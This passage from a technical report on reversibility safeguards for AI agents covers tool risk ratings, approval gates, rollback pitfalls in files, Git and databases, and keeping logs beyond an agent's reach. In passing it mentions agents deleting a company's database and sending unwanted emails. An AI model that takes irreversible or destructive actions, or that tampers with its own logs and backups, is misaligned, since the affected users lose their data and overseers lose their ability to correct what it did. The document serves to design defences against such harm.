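| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing git's list of staged changes | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Running a query that changes a database | Never run without approval |

An action can be reversed exactly only if it meets three conditions. The earlier state must have been recorded in full. The person or agent responsible must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because the company depended on Railway to recover the data.

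The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognize. This is the opposite of RAC's assumption, and much safer when the tool might delete something.

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted provisional ratings for 536 tools from 20 servers, rating 62% of them R0 and 21% R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. A team could use the registry as a starting point, but shouldn't give an agent permission to act based on a draft rating alone.

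Refusing irreversible actions can also block something the user wants, such as a purchase that nobody can reverse. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. In customer service tests, POLAR improved the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and stronger models often did worse with it.

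### When restoring a snapshot destroys newer work

A rollback can restore exactly what the agent changed and still cause a new loss. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent edited and a colleague then edited. They compared restoring the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and merging the two sets of changes.

| Later edit by the colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
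|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Rollback had similar problems in Git and databases. In one test, an agent made a commit and then a colleague made another. The usual command for undoing the latest commit undid the colleague's and kept the agent's. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's work also erased that row. A check that only compared the restored database with the original would have counted this as a success, because the two matched.

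An undo therefore needs a version precondition, just as an approved preview does. In the database tests, a reverse update that ran only if the row still held the agent's value restored the old value safely, and it did nothing if somebody had changed the row again. The tests were small and controlled, and the changes happened one after another, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

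PocketOS faced a similar risk on a larger scale. Simply replacing its old backup with the database Railway recovered could have erased any bookings made in the two days in between.

Staging has the same problem in reverse. If a developer edits a file while the agent has its own staged copy, committing the agent's version could overwrite the developer's edit. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

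### Effects that have left the machine

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a disclosure. If an agent posts a password publicly, the user can delete the post and change the password, which makes the leaked copy useless. But nothing similar can make leaked medical records useless. Waghmare and Sufi rate the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete the message later, because its readers may remember it.

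For payments and messages, the best remedy is usually a second action, such as a refund or a correction. Zhu and colleagues stress that this doesn't erase the original action and can also fail. A refund may also leave a fee unpaid or arrive too late for someone who needed the money for rent.

Restoring an agent's checkpoint can make matters worse. If the checkpoint dates from before a payment, the restored agent has no record of it and may pay again. Some of the unwanted emails in the Atomix test were sent this way, when a checkpoint was restored and the task retried. The log of external actions should therefore stay outside the state the harness rolls back, so the agent can check it before repeating anything.

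Saved copies and logs, like backups, have to be out of the agent's reach. YoloFS keeps its journal and staged files where the agent's commands can't access them.
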